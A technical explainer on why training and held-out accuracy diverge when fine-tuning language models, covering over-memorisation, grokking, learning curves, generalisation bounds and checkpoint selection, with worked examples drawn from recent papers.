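Even after the model gets every training example right, training keeps raising its confidence, because higher confidence still lowers the training loss. Held-out loss is lowest at a lower level of confidence. Suppose a model is right on 80% of held-out examples and equally confident in all its answers. Its held-out loss is lowest, at 0.50, when it gives its chosen label a probability of 0.8. The loss rises to 0.93 at a probability of 0.99 and to 1.38 at 0.999, although accuracy stays at 80%.

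At the final checkpoints of the language runs, after ten epochs, the average held-out loss on WiC was about 2.0. The fine-tuned models were right 70% of the time, but their loss was much higher than the 0.69 of a model that always gives both labels a probability of one half. If their correct answers added almost nothing to the loss, they typically gave the correct label a probability of roughly one in 800 when they were wrong.

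In the artificial data, the loss gap grew later in training than the accuracy gap. Held-out loss was lowest between epochs 6 and 11. On average, 87% of the growth in the loss gap came after that point, compared with 56% of the growth in the accuracy gap. In 12 of the 15 runs, held-out accuracy was at least as high at epoch 25 as at the point of lowest loss. A developer who stopped training as soon as held-out loss began to rise would often have given up some accuracy.

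Accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong, and flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that over two epochs, 60 of 1,000 training examples flip from wrong to right and 5 flip the other way. Among 500 held-out examples, 25 flip to right and 20 to wrong. Training accuracy rises by 5.5 points and held-out accuracy by 1, so the gap widens by 4.5 points. The held-out curve looks almost flat, although 9% of the held-out answers have flipped.

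### Over-memorisation in written solutions

Loss and accuracy can also diverge when a model writes out its reasoning. A mathematics problem has one right answer but many valid solutions, and the held-out loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the one solution in the data. Researchers often report this loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 16 tokens.

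Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B on MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics questions and worked solutions derived from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems). During training, perplexity on the GSM8K test questions fell and then rose, while accuracy stayed high. They call this over-memorisation, because the model has memorised its training data to excess but still has good test accuracy. In ordinary overfitting, accuracy would fall as well.

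A lower learning rate delayed over-memorisation but did not prevent it. Ruan and colleagues tried five learning rates with LoRA over ten epochs. At the lowest, 0.000002, training accuracy was below 70%, so the model had not even learned its training data. At 0.00002, test perplexity was still fairly low after ten epochs. At 0.0002 and 0.0005, it fell and then rose steeply. When they trained the model at 0.00002 for 20 epochs, test perplexity reached 16, similar to the level at 0.0002, while test accuracy remained above 70%.

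The number of trainable weights also mattered. When Ruan and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, test perplexity rose earlier, from about epoch 3. A version of LoRA with more trainable weights also gave higher perplexity than the standard one. Among three sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger models started with lower test perplexity, but it then rose faster.

Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy training loss, which at each step of a solution raises the score of the token in the reference solution and lowers the scores of all the others, including those that would begin an equally good solution. For example, a model working out 3 × 12 might start by multiplying with probability 0.6 and by adding 12 three times with probability 0.4. After more epochs, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.01. If a held-out reference solution uses addition, the loss on its first token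 rises from 0.92 to 4.6, even though the model still gets the correct answer, 36.

Ruan and colleagues tested this idea by changing the loss. They multiplied each token's loss by one minus the probability that the model already gave it, so a token at 0.99 counted for a hundredth as much. After ten epochs, test perplexity was less than half that of the ordinary method, while GSM8K accuracy was the same, 76.4%, so reaching that accuracy did not require perplexity to rise.

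The effect also appeared outside mathematics. After ten epochs of training on code, perplexity on HumanEval had risen from 1.66 to 4.08 and accuracy from 37.8% to 50.6%. On open-ended instructions, perplexity was lowest after one epoch, at 2.90, and reached 21.88 after ten. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to a reference model's in 5.9% of cases after one epoch and 10.8% after ten. The evidence from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is weaker. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 40.5 while accuracy held at around 25%, but each question has four options, so guessing would score about the same.

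To find out whether over-memorisation does any harm, Ruan and colleagues compared two checkpoints from one run at the 0.0002 learning rate. After epoch 3 the model scored 75.6% on GSM8K, and after epoch 10 it scored 76.4%. Test perplexity was 4.52 times higher at epoch 10, which corresponds to about 1.5 more units of loss per token. They then gave both checkpoints other tests:

| Test | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
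|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, original prompt | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K, average over four altered prompts | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Six other mathematics benchmarks, average | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Average mismatch between confidence and accuracy | 14.5 points | 20.4 points |

The altered prompts only added a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." A model that can solve the problem should not need the exact wording it saw in training. The later checkpoint lost 4.0 points on average and the earlier one lost 1.5, so the later one depended more on the familiar prompt.

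The drop on the other benchmarks is less convincing than it looks from the averages. Almost half of it comes from MMLU_STEM, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. MMLU questions have four options, so both checkpoints did worse than guessing, probably because the grader could not parse many of their answers. Without this benchmark, the average drop is about 1.2 points, and one of the remaining five benchmarks improved. Both comparisons also rest on a single training run, and changing the random seed can easily shift scores by one or two points.

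The effects on confidence and variety are clearer. At epoch 10, most of the model's answers had a confidence above 0.9, far more than its accuracy justified. Its answers to the same question were also more alike. When Ruan and colleagues let each checkpoint try a question several times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, the earlier checkpoint did better with three or more attempts. Training examples also became easier to identify. One method guesses from an example's loss alone whether it was in the training set, and its score rose from 58.5 to 72.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Because this method relies on the loss gap, a wider gap can expose private training data even when accuracy on new questions is no worse.

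Other measures of a model's text can get worse even when accuracy does not. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes fine-tuning a large model for five epochs and scoring it with ROUGE, which counts the words or word pairs that an answer shares with a reference text. The scores peaked at the second or third epoch and then dropped sharply, so the developers limited later fine-tuning to two or three epochs. They took the drop as a sign of serious overfitting, and it may well have been. But a model that has settled on one way of phrasing things would also lose ROUGE points when the references are worded differently, so the score alone can't show whether its answers became worse or just different.

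### Grokking, an exception from small networks

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI described a case in which the gap opened and then closed, which they called grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes the standard example. A small network learns modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. It soon gets nearly all its training problems right, but its test accuracy stays near chance until long after the training score has levelled off, then rises sharply.

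According to one explanation in the survey, two mechanisms inside the network compete, one that memorises the answers and one that computes them. The network learns to memorise sooner, but the computing mechanism can produce the same answers with smaller weights. Researchers usually train such networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which gradually shifts the network towards the computing mechanism. Researchers used this explanation to correctly predict ungrokking, in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising after further training on too few examples.

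In grokking, narrow learning comes first and general learning much later, which is the reverse of the order that Li and colleagues propose. This is probably because the small networks start from random weights and have to build any general method themselves, while a pretrained language model already has features that suit many examples and can use them from the first update.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, think grokking is unlikely to be common in fine-tuning. If it were, stopping when held-out accuracy levels off could mean missing a large improvement. They note that grokking appears mostly on small artificial datasets and tends to weaken as the dataset grows. When they wrote, attempts to produce its standard form in realistic settings had failed. Researchers have induced it on other kinds of data, but only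 by starting from unusually large random weights. Grokking also tends to look less dramatic in plots of loss than in plots of accuracy.

The most direct test for grokking in a fine-tuned language model was negative. The *PLLuM* developers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on its fine-tuning data for 200 epochs. The training loss settled very close to zero, but the checkpoints from epochs 100 and 200 had only modest results on the developers' benchmarks. The test covered one model and one dataset, so it can't rule out grokking elsewhere.

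Other reports of grokking in language models come from different kinds of training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) claims to be the first to show it in models trained by reinforcement learning, where a program checks each answer and rewards the model if it is correct. The paper uses families of programming problems designed to isolate particular strategies. A sudden jump in reward matches the original meaning of grokking only if the model had already mastered its training problems, because otherwise it has just learned them late. Reinforcement learning on a single example comes closer, since test accuracy can keep rising after the model has mastered that example. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) argues that grokking is not confined to artificial datasets and reports it on questions that require chaining several facts together, but only after the researchers adjusted the mix of training data.

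Two studies look for delayed generalisation, or grokking, in pretraining, where most text passes through the model about once and there is no separate held-out set. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that the usual comparison of training and test scores doesn't work there, so it adapts the definition of grokking. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) treated grammar tests as held-out if their key phrase had not occurred in a given stretch of the training text. They found delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena. Neither study involves repeated training on a small set of examples, which is what opens the gap in fine-tuning.

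## How does the gap change with the size of the training set?

The gap usually shrinks as the training set grows, and it shrinks from both sides. A model can fit a few hundred examples almost perfectly by learning their peculiarities. With more examples, the same weights have to cover more odd cases, so training accuracy tends to fall. Held-out accuracy tends to rise, because a pattern that appears by chance in a small sample is less likely to survive in a large one. A plot of both scores against the number of training examples is called a learning curve. These invented figures show the typical shape:

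| Training examples | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 98% | 66% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 77% | 16 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 16,000 | 88% | 84% | 4 |
| 64,000 | 87% | 85% | 2 |

Both scores approach 86%, the best this model can do on the task. Each row has four times as many examples as the one above, and the gain in held-out accuracy drops from 11 points to 5, then 2, then 1.

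The training accuracy of fine-tuned language models often doesn't follow this pattern, because the models can fit nearly every example if trained long enough, as in the ten-epoch runs by Li and colleagues. When training accuracy stays near 100% at every training set size, the gap can narrow only if held-out accuracy improves.

### Why the gap shrinks slowly

Theory can limit how large the gap is likely to be. For a single model fixed before anyone sees the data, the bound by Bandeira and colleagues leaves only the term for the finite sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is then no larger than a margin of

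√(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

With δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 points for 1,000 examples and 1.9 points for 4,000. Halving it always takes four times as many examples.

Fine-tuning chooses the model after seeing the data, so the margin has to cover every candidate it might have chosen. With 1,000 candidates, limiting each one's chance of exceeding its margin to 0.05/1,000 makes us at least 95% sure that none of them does. This adds ln 1,000 to the numerator under the root, so the margin for 1,000 examples grows from 3.9 to 7.0 points. At most 2^*C* candidates fit in a file of *C* bits, so covering all of them adds *C* ln 2 instead, and the penalty for choosing from the data grows with the length of the shortest file that describes the choice.

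A language model's weights take up billions of bits, which would make the margin useless. But the base model existed before the fine-tuning data came into play, so the file only has to describe the change that fine-tuning made. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use this to bound the gap after RLVR, a form of fine-tuning that rewards answers a program can check. With rewards of 0 or 1, the average reward is the accuracy. For *n* training prompts, *k* sampled answers to each prompt and an update that compresses to *C* bits, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

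population accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√*k*) · √((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*n*).

The 2 ln *C* term is there because the decoder must be able to tell where each file ends. The bound holds for all possible updates at once, so it applies however the developer found the one in use.

For an update of 100 bits, with δ = 0.05 and enough answers per prompt that 1/√*k* is negligible, the three terms in the numerator are 69.3, 9.2 and 3.7, which add up to 82.2. For 2,500 prompts, the margin is √(82.2/5,000), or 12.8 points. For 10,000 prompts, it is 6.4 points.

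The factor in front of the root comes from splitting the gap into two errors. The first arises because the training prompts may be easier for this model than prompts in general, and the second because the model may have been lucky in the *k* answers it gave to each prompt. To treat the randomness in the answers as independent of the model, Zhu and colleagues rewrite sampling as adding random noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest result, which gives the same distribution of answers. In the bound, the error from the answers is 1/√*k* times the error from the prompts, so with 64 answers per prompt it adds an eighth. Sampling more answers shrinks this error, but the error from the prompts shrinks only with more prompts or a shorter file.

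To get short files, Zhu and colleagues trained a "teacher" from Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary LoRA and RLVR. They then trained a "student" with a much smaller update to imitate the teacher's token probabilities. The student's update has 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values, and compresses to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits (under a kilobyte). The teacher's compressed update is 14,796 times larger on average.

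In four domains (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries), the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the base model's accuracy. These guarantees apply only to the student, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues applied ordinary LoRA directly to the same base model, the bound was vacuous.

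The guarantees also needed large training sets, from about 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts. The mathematics student, at 7,726 bits, had 456,285 prompts. By the formula, its bound allows 7.7 points for error from the sample of prompts and about 1 point for error from the sampled answers. Another 2.2 points come from estimating training accuracy on 4,096 of the prompts instead of all of them. With 10,000 training prompts, the error from the prompts alone would be 52 points, and with 2,500 it would exceed 100. Such a bound is therefore uninformative for a model of this kind trained on the few thousand examples common in fine-tuning.

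A held-out set gives a much better guarantee for the same number of prompts. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for a model chosen without looking at the evaluation prompts, which has no terms in *C*. With 2,500 held-out prompts and many answers to each, its margin is 2.7 points however large the update is.

### More examples or more updates?

A larger training set means more weight updates if the number of epochs stays fixed, or fewer passes through each example if the number of updates stays fixed, so an experiment can't change the size of the set alone. In their appendix on dataset size, Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA. At their standard settings of ten epochs and 128 examples per update, these sets would get about 390, 2,340 and 7,810 updates. To match the number of updates for the largest set, the smallest would need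 200 epochs and the middle one about 33.

| Training examples | Updates in 10 epochs | Epochs in 7,800 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 390 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 2,340 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 7,800 | 10 |

Comparing training sets of different sizes at a fixed number of epochs or a fixed number of updates doesn't isolate the effect of new examples. With epochs fixed, the model trained on the larger set gets more updates in which to fit its examples, which can hide some of the narrowing of the gap. With updates fixed, the model trained on the smaller set sees each example many more times. Repetition widens the gap by itself, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of a larger set.

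The best learning rate also depends on the size of the training set. Ruan and colleagues found that it fell from 0.0002 with 5,000 examples to 0.00002 with 100,000, while both rates worked well with 30,000. They attribute this to the larger number of updates. The largest set had twenty times as many updates as the smallest, at a tenth of the rate, so the total adjustment was of a similar order. A study that used one rate for all sizes would have handicapped the largest set at 0.0002 or the smallest at 0.00002.

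With the rate tuned for each size, larger training sets generally gave better test performance. Over-memorisation appeared at all three sizes, which is evidence that more data does not prevent it. The appendix reports only test accuracy and perplexity, so it can't show how the accuracy gap changed.

To separate the effect of training set size from that of repeated passes over the data, a study needs to vary both. It should train models on sets of several sizes, each for several numbers of epochs, and tune the learning rate for each combination. It should score every model on the same held-out examples and on a fixed sample of its own training set. Each smaller set should be a random subset of the larger ones, and the study should repeat the draw because a small set can be unusually good or bad by chance. It can then compare runs with equal numbers of epochs, and runs with equal numbers of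 updates. If a larger set gives a better held-out score in both comparisons, the new examples have helped.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, come close to this design. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models with LoRA on three business tasks, using 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 examples for one, two or four epochs. Two epochs on 10,000 examples involve as many updates as four epochs on 5,000. In all 12 pairs matched this way, the larger set gave a lower validation loss, by 16% on average.

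Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. This second result is harder to attribute to the size of the training set, because no two runs at those sizes have the same number of updates, so the runs with more examples probably had more training too.

Even with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four epochs gave a higher validation loss than the better of one and two epochs in all 12 series of runs. However, O'Neill and colleagues used a learning rate they had tuned on 5,000 examples and a single epoch. Since the best rate falls as the number of updates grows, the four-epoch runs might have done better with a lower rate.

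Adding examples also helped more on some tasks than on others. With one epoch of training, tripling the training set from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut validation loss by about 20% on a leasing task and 8% on a security task. The reductions were nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. These figures cover only validation loss, which can change independently of accuracy. The examples were also unusually clean, because a program had revised each answer until it passed the task's own evaluation.

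### Training and held-out scores together

The best recent evidence on both training and benchmark scores at several training-set sizes comes from RLVR. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 8, 32, 64, 512 or 2,048 prompts. They tracked accuracy on separate benchmarks and the training reward, which is the share of sampled answers to training prompts that are correct. They also recorded when the reward levelled off, defined as when it first reached 99% of its highest value in the run. The table gives results for training on eight mathematics prompts. MATH-500 is a benchmark of 500 competition problems, and the last column gives the average across the mathematics benchmarks.

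| Model | Updates until reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 by then | Lead of a 2,048-prompt run at the same update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | −1.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | −0.9 points |

Eight prompts were enough for the two Qwen models to gain about 30 points, and others have reported gains from a single prompt. When Qwen models were trained on mathematics or science, their accuracy on benchmarks in the same subject hardly depended on the number of training prompts.

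Llama behaved more like the textbook learning curve. On small sets its training reward quickly reached the maximum while its benchmark scores stayed low, and it needed at least 512 prompts to generalise well. This doesn't show in the last column of the table, which compares the runs early, at update 55. With 64 prompts per update, the 2,048-prompt run had gone through its data less than twice by then. The eight-prompt run had already seen each prompt 440 times, and its MATH-500 score never rose above its level at that point.

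Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, and the Qwen models also needed more data on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining text. How much a given number of examples narrows the gap therefore depends on the model's pretraining.

The gap between training reward and benchmark accuracy in these experiments partly reflects a difference in difficulty between the training prompts and the benchmarks. Rahman and colleagues kept only training prompts that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts before training, but did not filter the main mathematics benchmarks this way. How the gap changes with training set size is therefore more informative than its value at any one size.

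### Estimating how much data a task needs

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, mostly classification and question answering, with seven training set sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples. Performance on some tasks improved sharply with 50 examples, while on others it barely changed until the set passed a certain size and then improved a great deal. On most tasks it levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The score before fine-tuning poorly predicted how many examples a task needed.

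Je and Raffel measure a task's data efficiency by the area under its held-out learning curve. They plot the number of examples on a logarithmic scale and rescale accuracy so that 0 is the model's accuracy before fine-tuning and 1 is human-level accuracy, or the model's best score if that is higher. An area near 1 means a few examples are enough, and an area near 0 means even thousands help little.

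To predict the area without drawing the curve, they measure how similarly different examples would change the model's weights. They run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, take the 10% on which it is least confident, and label 32 of those. For each pair among the 32, they compute the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is 1 if both examples would move the weights in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. They then predict the area from the median similarity, using a regression they fitted on other tasks.

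If most examples change the model in the same way, a few should be enough to train it. This agrees with Li and colleagues' proposal about shared support.

The predicted area *a* then determines the whole curve, *x*^*p*, where *x* is the rescaled number of examples and *p* = (1 − *a*)/*a*. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5,000 examples and the developer wants 90% of the possible improvement. With an area of 0.8, *p* is 0.25 and the developer needs about 270 examples. With an area of 0.5, *p* is 1 and the developer needs about 2,100.

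The predicted area was off by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.13 for predictions based on the model's confidence or the size of the gradients. For the 90% target, labelling 5,000 examples at the start wasted about 2,600 labels per task. Labelling in stages and retraining each time wasted none but took five extra training runs. Starting from the predicted size wasted about 700 labels and took one extra run.

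The method assumes that the model can reach its ceiling within 5,000 examples. On MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance questions, accuracy was still below about 75% of human level after 10,000 examples, and the predictions were worse. The regression also has to be refitted for each family of models. When a larger training set gave a lower score, Je and Raffel replaced that score with the best one from a smaller set. That suits a developer who can always discard examples, but the curves can't show cases where more data lowered the score.

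### When is more data worth collecting?

A wide gap with high training accuracy suggests that the model has enough capacity but too few examples, so more data should help. A narrow gap with low accuracy on both the training and test sets suggests that more of the same data won't help much, and that a larger model, longer training or better inputs are more promising.

In the learning curve at the start of this section, training accuracy falls as data is added, so more data can raise held-out accuracy by at most the current gap. At 1,000 examples the gap is 16 points, and held-out accuracy can still rise by 9 points.

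The ceiling is much less useful when the model fits its training set perfectly. Suppose a model has the same held-out scores as in that table but gets 100% on the training set at every size. At 64,000 examples its gap is 15 points, but this is weak evidence that more data would help, because the last 48,000 examples raised held-out accuracy by only one point. A more reliable test is to train on a quarter, half and all of the existing data and see whether held-out accuracy is still climbing. This needs two extra training runs and no new labels.

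Even a good interpretation of the gap assumes that new examples will be drawn independently from the distribution the model will face and labelled correctly. Duplicates are not independent draws. Copying 1,000 examples ten times gives a file of 10,000, but one epoch on that file amounts to ten epochs on the original, and *n* in the bounds above is still 1,000.

Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the same problem. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared fine-tuning sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples. Larger sets generally did better, but some smaller sets with more varied wording in their responses beat larger, less varied ones. Adding machine-written examples can even make a model worse. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) fine-tuned two small models (124 million and 1 billion parameters) on text written by another language model, and found that larger sets led to poorer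 performance.

Wrong labels can cause a gap at any training set size. Suppose 20% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are flipped at random, in both the training and held-out sets. A model that has learned the true rule scores 80% on both sets and has no gap. A model that has memorised the training labels scores 100% on them and at most about 80% on the held-out set, so its gap is at least about 20 points, however large the training set is.

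Training accuracy may not reveal this. For some of 2,048 training prompts, Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers corrupted, test performance in most settings stayed close to the result with correct answers. At 50% and above, Llama's results on mathematics got worse, but its training reward rose almost exactly as it did with correct answers.

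One-sided data can make the gap look misleadingly small. If a kind of example is missing from both the training and the held-out set, neither score reflects it, and collecting more data from the same source doesn't help. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained small models on problems that never involved zero, and they struggled when tested on problems that did. When 64 examples involving zero made up 0.64% of the training data, a model the size of GPT-2 that had been pretrained on ordinary text scored above 60% on such problems. With 1,024 of them, about a tenth of the data, it averaged above 90%. A few dozen examples of the missing kind can thus help more than thousands of the familiar kind. Some failures are harder to fix, though, and in experiments on teaching models new facts, adding more data did not fix the failure.

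## Does a narrower gap mean a better model?

Computing the gap requires held-out accuracy, which already estimates how well the model will do on new examples of the same kind. Subtracting it from training accuracy doesn't improve that estimate. If one model gets 83% of a held-out set right and another gets 82% of the same set, the evidence that the first is better is the same whatever they scored in training.

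A narrow gap can also go with a bad model. These invented figures describe four fine-tuning runs from the same base model:

| Run | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 54% | 1 |
| B | 85% | 82% | 3 |
| C | 92% | 83% | 9 |
| D | 99% | 80% | 19 |

Run C has the highest held-out accuracy and the second-widest gap. Run A has the narrowest gap, but its held-out accuracy is 29 points lower than C's. From run D up the table, the gap narrows at every step, while held-out accuracy rises by 3 points, then falls by 1, then by 28. Whether a narrower gap means a better model depends on where the model is in this sequence, which can't be determined from the gap alone.

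In the extreme case, a model that guesses at random has an expected gap of zero. On yes-or-no questions with equally many of each answer, it scores about 50% on both the training set and the held-out set.

The training score is still useful for diagnosis. Suppose two models both get 80% of the held-out questions right, but one scored 81% in training and the other 99%. They should do equally well on new examples. However, the first has probably learned too little, while the second is more likely to need extra data or an earlier checkpoint. This diagnosis requires both scores, because a model that scored 99% in training and 98% on held-out questions would also have a gap of one point.

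### Narrowing the gap by learning less

A developer can narrow the gap without making the model any better, by limiting what the model learns from the training set. There are at least four ways to do this.

- **Stopping early.** Going back from run D to run C helps, but going back to run A throws away most of what the model learned.
- **Strong regularisation.** Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a close fit, such as a penalty on large weights. In LoRA, an extreme penalty pulls the added weights to zero, which leaves the base model with its original scores.
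- **Too low a learning rate.** At the lowest rate that Ruan and colleagues tried, the model got less than 70% of its training examples right after ten epochs.
- **Too little capacity.** A model with few trainable weights can't fit its examples closely, whether the details it misses are useful or not.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the last effect by varying the rank of LoRA, which sets the number of added weights, on two models and two business tasks. In every case, validation loss was 0.006 to 0.010 higher at rank 8 than at rank 64. Raising the rank from 64 to 128 changed the loss by less than 0.001. These runs lasted a single epoch, so the models had little chance to overfit. Ruan and colleagues trained for ten epochs and found that more trainable weights made test perplexity rise sooner.

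A narrower gap is an improvement only if held-out accuracy has not fallen. Suppose a model has 95% training accuracy and 85% held-out accuracy. A change to the training recipe that gives 88% and 86% shrinks the gap from 10 points to 2 and makes the model better, while one that gives 84% and 81% shrinks the gap to 3 points but makes the model worse. When Li and colleagues evened out the strength of each example's gradient, the gap narrowed but held-out accuracy fell slightly.

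### Scoring checkpoints by their gap

Some developers nevertheless build the gap into their choice of model. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tuned three models of the BERT family, which classify text but do not write it, on film reviews, news topics and encyclopedia entries. Training lasted up to four epochs, with a checkpoint after each. The paper defines a score for choosing among them:

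score = F1_val − |F1_val − F1_train|.

F1 measures classification quality by combining the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. The version here averages over the classes, and on these balanced datasets it is nearly the same as accuracy.

Suppose one checkpoint has an F1 of 99 on the training set and 90 on the validation set, and another has 88 and 86. Subtracting the gap from the validation F1 gives 90 − 9 = 81 for the first and 86 − 2 = 84 for the second. A developer who follows this rule would deploy the second checkpoint, which is 4 points worse on new examples.

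When training F1 is above validation F1, the formula simplifies to 2·F1_val − F1_train, which ranks checkpoints in the same order as validation F1 minus half of training F1. A later checkpoint therefore scores higher only if its validation gain is more than half its training gain, even though any validation gain makes it the better model. In the invented example of shared and narrow support, where learning carries over less and less as training proceeds, the same rule applied to loss would end training just after epoch 2, with about 15% of the possible fall in held-out loss still to come. When validation F1 is the higher of the two, the formula reduces to F1_train, and the validation score drops out.

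Valdes Gonzalez argues that the penalty is justified because validation scores are noisy. A checkpoint might score best through chance or a temporary effect of training, and a wide gap is supposed to be a sign that its high score is unreliable.

The worry about noise is well founded. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that almost all of a winning checkpoint's lead over the last checkpoint was luck. They took 75 completed fine-tuning runs on mathematics and common-sense questions, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints, and randomly split the test questions in half 200 times per run. For each split, they picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. On average, the chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it and by 0.05 points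 on the other half.

Penalising the gap does not remove the luck in a validation score. When a checkpoint happens to do well on the validation questions, its validation F1 rises and its gap shrinks, so it gains on both terms of the penalised score (validation F1 minus the gap). Suppose two checkpoints both have a training F1 of 95 and a true F1 of 85, but on the validation set one scores 85 and the other gets a lucky 86. The lucky checkpoint leads by 1 point on validation F1 and by 2 points on the penalised score, 77 to 75.

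Noise also shrinks as the validation set grows, whereas the penalty does not. The validation sets in this study had between 3,800 and 63,000 examples. At the accuracies the models reached, the standard error of a single score is at most about 0.4 points. For the models scoring 90 and 86 on 12,500 validation examples, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.44 points, even if the two never make the same mistake. The penalised score would still reverse the 4-point lead, which is nine times that standard error.

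With only 100 validation examples, the standard error could be nearly 5 points, and the lead might well be chance. In that case, it makes sense to collect more validation examples or compare fewer checkpoints. Chang and colleagues found that using about 300 validation examples instead of 32 raised the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy by 0.32 points in mathematics, and using 1,024 instead of 32 raised it by 0.87 points on common-sense questions.

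How much the penalty reduced performance in practice is unclear. Valdes Gonzalez also describes choosing the epoch with the highest validation F1, without mentioning the gap, so either rule could have produced the published results. Validation performance usually peaked within the first epoch, and with at most four checkpoints available, the two rules may often have selected the same one.

A similar penalty appears outside language models. Shu (2026), in *Validation-Frontier Representation Selection under Constrained Observation*, compared nine ways of presenting data to simple classifiers on three small tables of measurements. One was an automatic selector whose score subtracts penalties for the gap, the number of features, and instability between validation and test results. The selector had the smallest gap, 2.4 points compared with 5.4 for the raw features, but its accuracy (averaged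 over classes) was lower, at 92.6% compared with 94.5%. The penalty on the number of features may explain part of the difference, since the selector used about half as many.

Among the other methods, the size of the gap was only loosely related to accuracy. The method with the widest gap, 14.3 points, was also the least accurate, but four methods with gaps between 5.4 and 6.0 points ranged in accuracy from 86.7% to 94.5%.

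### Validation accuracy, validation loss or the last checkpoint

If the gap is a poor guide to the best checkpoint, a developer needs another way to choose one. The usual candidates are the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the lowest validation loss. A developer can also keep the last checkpoint.

Chang and colleagues compared these rules on the same runs, using separate questions to choose the checkpoint and to test it. They also tried a rule that needs no correct answers. It collects every checkpoint's answer to each validation question, takes the most common one, and keeps the checkpoint that agrees with these majority answers most often. The table shows test accuracy relative to the last checkpoint, in percentage points:

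| Rule | Mathematics (60 runs) | Common sense (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest validation accuracy | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Most agreement with the majority | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 | −0.96 |

The 95% intervals for the two rules based on answers include zero, so neither rule was clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint. The intervals for validation loss lie entirely below zero. Results also varied a lot around these averages. In mathematics, choosing by validation accuracy beat the last checkpoint in 9 of 19 combinations of model and training set-up and did worse in the other 10.

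This result is further evidence against judging a model by its gap. Training accuracy rarely falls late in a run, so the last checkpoint probably has one of the widest gaps. If wide gaps reliably indicated a worse model, the last checkpoint should have performed clearly worse than one chosen by validation accuracy, but it did not. The runs were short, at most 756 updates, so the result might not hold for a model trained far beyond the point of overfitting.

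Validation loss can mislead even more when the model has to act over many steps. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned agents to imitate a stronger model's demonstrations and measured validation loss on demonstrations for 818 held-out tasks. The loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint that solved the most tasks always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9. Part of the most successful checkpoint's lead is luck, because the researchers picked it using the same questions they scored it on, but the drop is too large for luck to explain all of it.

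As with over-memorisation, the likely reasons are that the model becomes overconfident and settles on one way of reaching an answer, which raises the loss without necessarily reducing the number of correct answers.

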